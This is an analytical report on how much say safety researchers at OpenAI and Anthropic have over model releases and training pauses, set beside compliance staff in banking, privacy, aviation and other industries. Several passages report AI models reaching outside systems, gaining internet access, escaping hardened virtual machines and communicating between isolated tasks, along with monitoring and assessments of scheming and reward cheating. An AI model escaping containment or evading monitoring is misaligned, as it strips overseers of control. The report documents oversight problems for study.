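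The dates of the two requests, the reasons for them, and the name of whoever first worried about the models are not public. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff, so they probably learned the worrying facts from documents written by OpenAI's employees. If so, researchers' tests contributed to at least two delays. This is an inference from how such committees work, and Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't confirm it.

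The law may have played a part. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, one of their conditions was that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release. The committee was using a power the states had insisted on if its two requests came after that, and one OpenAI had given it voluntarily if they came before. The states' leverage came from their oversight of a charity, not from a law about AI.

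### OpenAI stops training twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached outside systems during tests. The company then held back some of its own work several times in three months:

- **July:** It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let the work resume piece by piece.
- **7 August:** It determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber capability, and slowed work on it.
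- **18 August:** It announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
- **28 August:** It restarted its largest run.
- **20 September to 1 October:** It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.
- **23 October:** It announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

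The August pause was narrower than some headlines implied. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and all work on customer products continued. Even so, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

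OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that its models had reached outside systems, which would have alarmed management whatever researchers thought. The second was preliminary evidence from testing, unrelated to the July incident, that Astra might be dangerous. The company acted on that evidence before the model had harmed anyone, which is how the Preparedness Framework is meant to work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

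This is the best public example of OpenAI acting on a safety measurement, but it came about a month after the incident, when executives were already frightened. A similar result with a launch date approaching and nothing in the news would better test the researchers' authority.

OpenAI didn't name the people who raised the concern in August or those who made the decision. The two employees who had warned executives about security by e-mail may have had the same weaknesses in mind. If so, they got roughly what they wanted a few months later, but the executives were persuaded by the incident rather than the e-mail.

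OpenAI cited only its own framework in its explanation, not any law. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also going through a voluntary federal review process whose details were secret. On 2 August, five days before OpenAI slowed Astra, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. OpenAI didn't connect the two events in its announcement.

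Under the new monitoring arrangements, software watches models during reinforcement learning and during evaluations that involve tools. If it finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity".

Under this procedure, the work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe, whereas a researcher who objects to a release usually has to persuade an executive that the model is dangerous. This is probably the most practical authority that OpenAI has publicly given to working staff, but it has limits. The research team that wants the run to continue is one of the three teams on the call. The procedure also begins with a software alarm, so a researcher who only has a bad feeling about a run doesn't get the same 30-minute deadline.

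OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, while much other work on Astra stayed paused. The order in which a company allocates a scarce resource is good evidence of its priorities. The Superalignment team did not get similar priority.

The September pause suggests that the August measures weren't enough. This time OpenAI stopped evaluation as well as training, again because of something a model had done. It then said it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training (Campbell, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company built offline environments and set its strongest models to attack them. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other.

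The second pause produced a firm technical rule that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. That's good for safety and gives researchers one less thing to argue about. It's still unclear whether any researcher had asked for offline training before September and, if so, what answer they got.

### Delays at Anthropic

In Anthropic's most relevant case, the company delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, according to a spokesperson cited in a single sentence of *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, so delaying it delays every later stage. No release rule would have required the delay, since the model didn't exist yet.

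The spokesperson's reported remark doesn't include the name of the model, the length of the delay or who asked for it. "Security" could mean protecting the model from theft or protecting the outside world from the model. If it meant preventing theft, the request probably came from security engineers, whose standing may be quite different from that of alignment researchers. The spokesperson also had a reason to mention the delay, because the reporter was asking about employees who feared that the company would put profit first. The remark is still useful because it was a claim about something the company had already done, whereas a promise of future caution is easy to make.

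Amodei had argued publicly for slowing down before he announced Anthropic's November pause in general releases. Researchers who wanted a pause were asking him for something he already favoured, so it is hard to measure how much they influenced his decision.

The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 is the only case in which a law clearly kept a model from customers. The government raised the concern and made the decision under export rules, so the case provides no evidence about the standing of Anthropic's safety researchers, though a count of "models held back by regulation" would still include it.

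### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the week of 28 September 2026. That same week, it published the guidelines that let its head of safety veto a training run.

According to the first reports, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation. Sinkewicz (2026) relayed this account from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. The three responded on 8 October with an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

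OpenAI told CBS News that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said that its work required a high degree of trust, but didn't say publicly what each person had done.

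The three gave a separate explanation for each case. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time" and that he had tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

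Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad intentions. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, coordinated with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before he shared anything. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

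Wang's case, on their account, was about her access to an executive's e-mail. She had permission to read it for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, but IT didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again.

The three also denied being the source of a press report about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and pointed out that the report had damaged their own work on the subject. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo, but wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised the matter with them.

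The main disagreement is about how clear the rules were. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers described norms that were still forming and that their managers had approved in practice. Either the dated written policies or the investigation's findings would do much to settle this. Both accounts could be partly true if an employee broke a written rule while doing what a manager encouraged.

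By OpenAI's account, this case didn't involve a safety objection. By the researchers' account, they lost their jobs because of safety work, but even they don't describe asking OpenAI to stop a particular model and being refused. The case therefore shouldn't count as a vetoed launch or an ignored warning. It is still relevant to safety researchers' standing, because they often need to talk to outside experts, and these three either misjudged what OpenAI allowed or couldn't rely on the permission they thought they had. According to the letter, former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That is plausible whichever account is right, since employees saw the dismissals but not the evidence.

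In their letter, the researchers appealed to OpenAI's mission, working norms and public promises. They didn't mention California's protection for AI whistleblowers, which had been in force since January. They asked the company to keep its models monitorable, to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to honour its commitment to embed outside assessors. They could quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", so the researchers and their management seem to have agreed at least about that danger.

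### Outside assessors with less access than promised

Anthropic had said that it would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to offer less access.

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the long quotations in Mowshowitz's essay *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

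| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models would secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Six weeks on site |
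| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Depending on the assessment, the assessing organisations can use unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, which outsiders would not normally see. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo may explain publicly what it could not check. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

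The assessors have less access than employees, however. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to staff and that none could read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

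The rules on conversations matter most to OpenAI's own researchers. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the discussion becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee tried to go around management by taking a concern to an assessor, management would soon hear about it under these rules. The employee would also remember that OpenAI had recently fired a colleague who says he lost his job over how he talked to METR.

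By 4 December, Apollo had already complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer on either of its main questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive assessment is still of some use if the report explains why it was inconclusive, but it would do little to help a researcher inside OpenAI who wanted outside support for an objection.

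Goodfire's independence is also in question. Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work, and he noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea.

OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, and according to Mowshowitz it didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is voluntary, but citing it is the closest anyone at OpenAI comes to citing a law in these cases. The choice was also convenient, because four assessors with limited access may well satisfy the Accord and fall short only of what Altman had promised. The specific promise about 20% of computing power was similarly restated in a form that was easier to keep.

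Mowshowitz was nonetheless glad the assessments were happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange them. Outside assessors can attract attention. According to NPR, a recent METR report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development led to calls for new regulation. Such publicity can help researchers inside a company, who usually can't publish their worries.

### A petition and a good deal of fear

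The most visible collective action by staff was a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Korbak and colleagues report in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. That was between 5% and 9% of the company, based on its size in early 2026 and its hiring plans for the year. By any plausible count, OpenAI had far fewer specialists in long-term AI risk, so the concern had spread well beyond them. But the use of a petition suggests that the signers couldn't make the decision themselves.

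The letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", which later appeared in the titles of OpenAI's August announcement and Amodei's essays. If that is right, the industry's leaders got their word for slowing down from a safety researcher. This is real influence, but using the word does not require the companies to delay anything.

By late November, employees at both companies were worried about models that the public had never seen. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models inside the company, others wanted to stop training new ones, and some thought the technical problems could still be solved. Mills gave no number for "many", and some of the sources were outside the companies, so the article can't show how common each view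 was. It does show that safety staff don't share a single judgement that executives can accept or reject.

Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. In public, however, some executives sound much like their staff. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", while quoting an essay by his chief executive. The employees doubted whether their leaders would act on such concerns when it cost money.

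OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly, and gave the delayed pretraining as an example. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The spokesperson's point matters for authority as well as safety. If a company keeps its strongest model for its own use, there may be no launch for a board committee to delay. The employees who most wanted the model withheld from the public would then have put it outside the authority of several of the people who could have stopped it.

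### Why the public cases mislead

News coverage of pauses and resignations doesn't show how often safety researchers get their way, because it leaves out the objections that management accepts or rejects quietly. Suppose that researchers at a company raise twenty serious objections in a year. Management quietly accepts eight and quietly rejects ten, one leads to a public pause, and one ends in a public resignation. The researchers got their way nine times. If management had instead quietly accepted one and quietly rejected seventeen, they would have got their way only twice, but the newspapers would have carried the same two stories.

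The real cases came to light in odd ways. The delays Kolter described became public because Musk sued OpenAI, and Anthropic's delayed pretraining became public because a reporter asked about frightened employees. The failure over Superalignment's computing power came out after people had left. If Musk had settled the case before Kolter testified, OpenAI's board committee would now appear never to have delayed anything. Kolter's remark about "many other times" is rare evidence of successes that drew no publicity, and there is no reason to think the lawsuit revealed all of them.

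Objections that are quietly overruled are at least as hard to see. A researcher who loses an argument about a launch usually goes back to work. If the model then causes no visible harm, nobody has a reason to revisit the decision, even if the researcher was right about the risk and the company was lucky. Some people never raise their objections because they expect to lose or don't want to become known for objecting. If the dismissals at OpenAI have made people more cautious, as the three researchers fear, the number of recorded objections could fall even as more researchers become worried.

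The bias has also changed over time, so comparing 2023 with 2026 is risky. According to The Decoder, Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had removed contract clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. Before then, a researcher who left after losing an argument might have had to choose between describing it and keeping a large sum of money. More public complaints since 2024 may mean that OpenAI treats its researchers worse, or only that complaining now carries less financial risk.

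Companies also choose which successes to announce. In the autumn of 2026 a pause was good publicity because legislators were drafting bills and Anthropic was selling shares to investors. The announced pauses were still real, but a company is more likely to announce one when outsiders already know about the incident that caused it. The published pauses will therefore make incidents look more important, and researchers' advice less important, than they were.

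### The cases side by side

In these cases, the public record doesn't show a company stopping because a named safety researcher objected to a model. The slowing of Astra comes closest, since it followed a test result. Researchers may have started several of the others, because a blank under "Who raised it" means only that outsiders don't know who did. All the cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show what happens at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

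| Case | Who raised it | Who decided | What prompted it | What changed | Law cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | The team's researchers | OpenAI's management | Unknown | The team closed, and a broader pledge replaced the promise | No |
| Two formal requests to delay OpenAI models, by May 2026 | Unknown | Safety and Security Committee | Unknown | Delays, without pushback | Unknown |
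| Warning about security at OpenAI, 2026 | Two employees | Top executives | The employees' e-mail | Nothing at the time | None reported |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | US government | US government | Export rules | Customers lost access | Yes, on exports |
| Slowing of Astra and pause in training, August 2026 | Unnamed | OpenAI, no person named | Models reaching outside systems, and test evidence on Astra | Two-week pause, tighter security and monitoring | No, only OpenAI's framework |
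| Second OpenAI pause, September to October 2026 | Unnamed | OpenAI, no person named | A research model getting online | Training without internet access | None reported |
| Dismissal of three OpenAI researchers, autumn 2026 | Disputed | OpenAI | Disputed | Three safety researchers lost their jobs | No |
| Pacing the Frontier petition, 2026 | Signers including 394 OpenAI employees | No single decision | Worry about the pace of development | No decision publicly tied to it | Unknown |
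| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Altman promised them after Anthropic made a similar pledge | OpenAI | The White House Accord, on OpenAI's account | Four assessors with limited access | No, a voluntary agreement |
| Delayed pretraining at Anthropic, by November 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic, no person named | A need for more security | Later start for one model | None reported |
| Pause in Anthropic's general releases, November 2026 | Unknown | Announced by the chief executive | A wish to improve safety | New advanced models held back from general release | Unclear |

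## Whether compliance departments gave technical experts more say in other industries

AI companies have employed people to comply with AI laws for only a few years. American employers have had equal-opportunity offices since the 1960s, and internet companies, banks and aircraft makers also added compliance posts after new rules. A bigger compliance department did not reliably give technical experts more say in any of these cases. The best evidence of influence comes from banks whose risk managers had high rank and an attentive board. Aircraft engineers got legal protection from provisions that Congress wrote specifically for them.

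### Equal-opportunity offices

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but Congress didn't clearly define discrimination. According to *Organizations and Law*, a podcast guide to the research from Talking About Organizations, employers therefore had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance.

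The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a nationwide survey of 346 organisations to model how equal-opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules spread. Her explanation starts with the law, which was vague, dealt more with procedures than with results, and was weakly enforced. Employers couldn't be sure what a judge would count as discrimination, but they could be fairly sure that a judge would want to see some effort. An office with a director and a written policy made that effort visible, and it needn't stop managers hiring whom they liked.

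Symbolic compliance in this sense isn't necessarily fraud, since the director may be sincere and the office may in time change who gets hired. But the employer gets much of the legal benefit whether or not hiring changes, so its executives have little reason to check whether the office is effective.

Courts can make the symbol more valuable. Edelman called the wider process legal endogeneity, in which the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what the law means. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises how this can happen in privacy law. Judges first mention a company's procedures, then treat them as relevant to whether it complied, and finally accept them as compliance.

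Edelman measured the spread of offices and rules, so the 1992 study can't show how much they changed hiring. It also included no group comparable to safety researchers. But Edelman's explanation of why compliance offices appear does apply to AI companies. California's SB 53 is also vague and procedural, with small fines, so under Edelman's theory, compliance departments at AI companies would grow whether or not the companies' models became safer.

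One example comes from AI itself, though not from the largest companies. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined model cards, the descriptive pages that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Of the 1,394 cards that mentioned the EU's AI Act, 1,128 (81%) carried short statements about who was responsible for compliance rather than how anyone had achieved it. Writing such a statement is about the least a developer can do to comply. The study may have missed some compliance work, because its data end on 3 September 2026, about a month after some of the Act's transparency duties began to apply, and because a developer can document compliance without naming the Act.

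### Privacy officers and the engineers who never met them

Privacy hiring at technology companies is the closest match for the policy and compliance hiring at AI companies. The law professor Ari Waldman notes in *Industry Unbound* (2021) that technology companies have hired thousands of privacy professionals, lawyers and data protection officers. Researchers disagree about how much difference this hiring made.

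Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, take the optimistic view. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed chief privacy officers whom peers had identified as industry leaders. They later extended the research to five countries and almost 100 interviews, including some with regulators. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, they reported that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, two countries with very different laws.

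Both countries had ambiguous regulation. According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground*, first published in 2015, companies there had the strongest privacy management, while companies in more rule-bound France and Spain tended towards compliance processes. This is some evidence against reading Edelman as showing that vague law produces merely symbolic offices.

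The regulator may explain the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan gave part of the credit in the United States to the Federal Trade Commission, which could pursue companies for treating consumers unfairly without first writing detailed rules. A company with an active, unpredictable regulator needs someone who can judge what will get it into trouble next year. A clerk can follow detailed rules, and a policy document is enough when the regulator is inactive.

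Bamberger and Mulligan chose interviewees with a reputation for doing the job well and asked them about their own field. This is a good way to learn how the best departments work, but it can't show how common such departments are.

Waldman put the question to engineers and product designers as well. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2017), he accepted that chief privacy officers could set policy at the top but argued that they could not, by themselves, get privacy into a company's routine work. Some of the people he interviewed agreed that privacy mattered but said their job was to write code. One typical answer, which he recounted in IAPP's *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, was "Other people do privacy." (IAPP is the privacy profession's own association.)

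Waldman (2020) argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that the problem went beyond engineers' attitudes. He interviewed privacy professionals and executives at firms selling compliance products, watched product demonstrations and read the industry's literature. He concluded that toothless training, audits and paper trails were taking the place of real protection. His book drew on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. The privacy scholar who interviewed him for TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* admired the book but thought that many privacy laws and programmes were generally a good thing, despite their serious shortcomings.

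Both sides could be right about the people they interviewed. A chief privacy officer can win a place in executive meetings while the company's engineers never talk to anyone from the privacy department. If so, a researcher who interviewed only the heads of policy and compliance at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably get too favorable an impression.

The comparison works better for AI companies' compliance staff than for their safety researchers. Safety researchers can read the code, run the model and build the safeguard themselves, which most privacy lawyers can't. But since 2018, EU law has barred companies from dismissing or penalising a data protection officer for doing the job, and the officer must report directly to the highest level of management. None of the AI rules discussed earlier gives safety researchers both that protection and that reporting line.

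### Bank risk officers

Banks provide the best statistics, because they publish a lot about their managers and their share prices show trouble quickly. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, examined 72 listed American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It tested whether banks with powerful risk managers took less dangerous risks. The main alternative hypothesis was that banks appointed risk managers without real power, merely to satisfy regulators.

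To measure power, Ellul and Yerramilli collected six facts about each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009, mostly from its public filings:

| Component | What it records |
|---|---|
| Risk officer | Whether one official manages risk across the whole bank |
| Rank | Whether that official is an executive officer |
| Top pay | Whether the official is among the five best-paid executives |
| Relative pay | The official's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay |
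| Committee experience | Whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has a background in banking or finance |
| Committee activity | Whether the committee met more often than the average for that year |

They combined the six into a single index by principal component analysis. In outline, the index is

index = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆

where each z is one of the components, rescaled so that all six have the same average and spread, and each w is a weight. The method picks the weights that make the index vary as much as possible from bank to bank, provided that their squares add up to one. Components that tend to go together get the largest weights. This spared Ellul and Yerramilli from deciding for themselves whether pay matters more than meetings, but it also means that the index can't show which component does the work.

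The study's outcome measure was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. The average was 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk the next year in the simplest comparison between banks, and 13.2% lower in a comparison of each bank with itself over time. A typical loss of 4.7% on a very bad day would shrink to between 4.4% and 4.1%. That is a modest gain, though banks with a high index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

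A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and respect its risk managers, without either causing the other. Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's own results support this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. To get better evidence of causation, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998. Higher predicted values still went with lower tail risk, and they concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result.

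The change over time matters most for the argument about AI companies. The share of the banks with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, the year the banking system nearly collapsed. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them. Looking only at the number of risk officers would have made the change seem a complete success.

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. These requirements allowed a cleaner test. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had one, and banks just above each threshold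 with banks just below it.

They found that having the committee or the officer did not reduce risk. One of the two methods produced weak evidence that having the officer increased it. Risk fell after the law, but the new posts don't seem to have been the reason. Banks also wrote about risk more, with the average annual report using the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues saw their findings as complementing Ellul and Yerramilli's, since they measured whether a bank had the post, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong its risk management was. They also defined the post more narrowly, counting only executives with "risk" in their titles, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli also counted others, such as a chief compliance officer responsible for the whole bank. The threshold comparison applies to medium-sized and large banks, but not the very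 largest. Even so, the two studies together are good evidence that creating a post does little unless its holder has power.

A company can also give power to an expert who wants the wrong thing. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin asked in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) why banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to buy more of the new, complex derivatives. The study covered the 157 largest American banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

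Part of their answer was that the officers had their own agenda of maximizing profit for a given amount of risk. According to the American Sociological Association, Pernell said that the officers had "rebranded themselves" and treated the bank's safety margin as money that wasn't earning a return for shareholders. The other part was moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something that feels responsible. Other managers may have become less careful because the bank had a risk officer.

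A head of safety at an AI company resembles a bank's risk officer more than a compliance lawyer does, because both are expert managers who judge how much danger is acceptable. Most of Ellul and Yerramilli's index would also be easy to calculate for an AI company with listed shares. The outcome would be harder to measure, because a bank has about 13 bad days a year to study and nobody has a yearly series of near-catastrophes for AI models. A bank's shareholders also bear the loss from its bad days, whereas people outside the company would bear much of the harm from an AI catastrophe, so an AI company's board has less reason to reward caution.

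### Aircraft engineers who worked for Boeing and the regulator

Engineers who certified aircraft had more formal authority than any other group in this section. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these authorised representatives could withhold an approval that the aircraft needed. They also depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions.

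In November 2016, two years before the first 737 MAX crash, an internal Boeing survey found that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and, perhaps worse, that 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. DeFazio and Larsen, two senior members of the House Transportation Committee, published these figures in a letter to colleagues. The survey is strong evidence because Boeing collected the answers itself, before there was a crash to explain.

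The two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose of the aircraft down when it shouldn't have. The committee's investigation found failures at several points between an engineer's concern and a change to the aircraft:

- **Inside Boeing.** An authorised representative raised concerns internally in 2016. They never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design changes, according to Business Jet Traveler.
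- **Between Boeing and the FAA.** Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume four. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.
- **Inside the FAA.** Managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", as Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quoted the committee's report.

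Like the House committee, the FAA was concerned about possible undue pressure on unit members. It sent Boeing letters of investigation about this in June 2019 and March 2020, according to an inspector general's report cited by Claims Journal (2020).

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which protected the engineers directly rather than telling manufacturers to hire more compliance staff. The FAA must now approve each new unit member. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member's work, for instance by making threats or assigning conflicting duties, can personally face a civil penalty. Manufacturers may not stop unit members from talking to the FAA, and the Act gives manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection.

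An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against engineers. Some opportunities remained, particularly through decisions about pay and about whom to lay off first.

Aviation's protections suit AI companies better than the rest of its system does. No government agency certifies AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft, so safety researchers have no official approval to withhold. AI researchers also still disagree about what a good test would be, whereas aviation has had agreed tests for decades. But launch deadlines create much the same pressure at AI companies, and the right to talk to the regulator would matter to researchers who have seen OpenAI dismiss a colleague in a dispute about contact with an outside evaluator.

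### Ethics staff inside technology companies

Technology companies' ethics teams are the closest comparison to AI safety teams, and researchers have interviewed many of their members. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, interviewed 25 practitioners and found individuals championing ethics without much company support. Their work was rarely a priority in product schedules, performance measures discouraged colleagues from helping, and frequent reorganisations broke up the teams. The underlying study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), describes company policies, everyday practices and final outcomes as "decoupled", meaning that a company can improve one without changing the others.

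Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers. The interviewees had a fair amount of control over finding and measuring problems but much less over fixing them, which, unlike measuring, might delay a launch. One applied scientist, brought in three months before a major launch, recalled the message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

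Several interviewees didn't want to make the final decision. They saw their job as supplying good analysis to product managers, who also had to weigh cost and usefulness. This makes it harder to measure experts' standing by counting how many have veto power, because some would turn it down.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the newest overview and covers 161 studies published up to August 2025. It reports some improvements since 2023. Companies increasingly have specialised posts, regular fairness tests and required documentation, where earlier studies found a few enthusiasts improvising. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than the rest of AI development, which practitioners had also complained about before.

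Most of this research consists of people describing their own jobs. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic often have scarcer skills than ethics staff and work closer to the model, which should give them more bargaining power. The gap between measuring a problem and fixing it probably exists for them too, because it comes from the cost of delay, which is higher for a frontier model than for most products.

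### How compliance staff strengthen experts

Lawyers can persuade executives when engineers have failed to. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer said a regulation required something, it would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Legal risk was the most effective argument ethics staff had, because it turned a speculative harm into a possible lawsuit with a known opponent. Ahlawat and colleagues left legal and policy teams out of their sample, so this favorable view of lawyers comes from people who needed their support.

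Existing or expected regulation has also led some companies to set up well-funded teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use this effect. Inspections under the EU Code could have the same effect at AI companies.

The third benefit is that ethics review gets a fixed place in the schedule. At the more mature companies in the 2024 study, a product had to pass an ethics review just as it had to pass a privacy or security review, especially if legal and policy staff had marked it as high-risk. Product teams knew the review was coming and had to think about harms beforehand. Ethics staff no longer had to search the company for teams willing to involve them.

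Access to the board is harder to document. The bank studies suggest that an active, knowledgeable risk committee matters, and compliance officers often report to such committees. But if a compliance officer briefs the directors without the technical expert, the expert hasn't gained access to the board.

### How they weaken experts

Compliance work can crowd out other work that an expert thinks is important. Some of the ethics staff said their teams had moved so far towards legal compliance that explainability and users' control over products lacked resources. A manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix done when it would hurt the product and there was no immediate legal risk. If an AI researcher wants to test for a danger that no statute mentions, a colleague could now use the legal argument against the researcher by asking which law requires the test.

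Legal and policy departments can also take over the decision about what counts as harm. At some companies, ethics engineers built the filters and classifiers that enforced policies set by these departments. The engineers had some influence because their tools reached every product, but the departments had decided what the tools were for.

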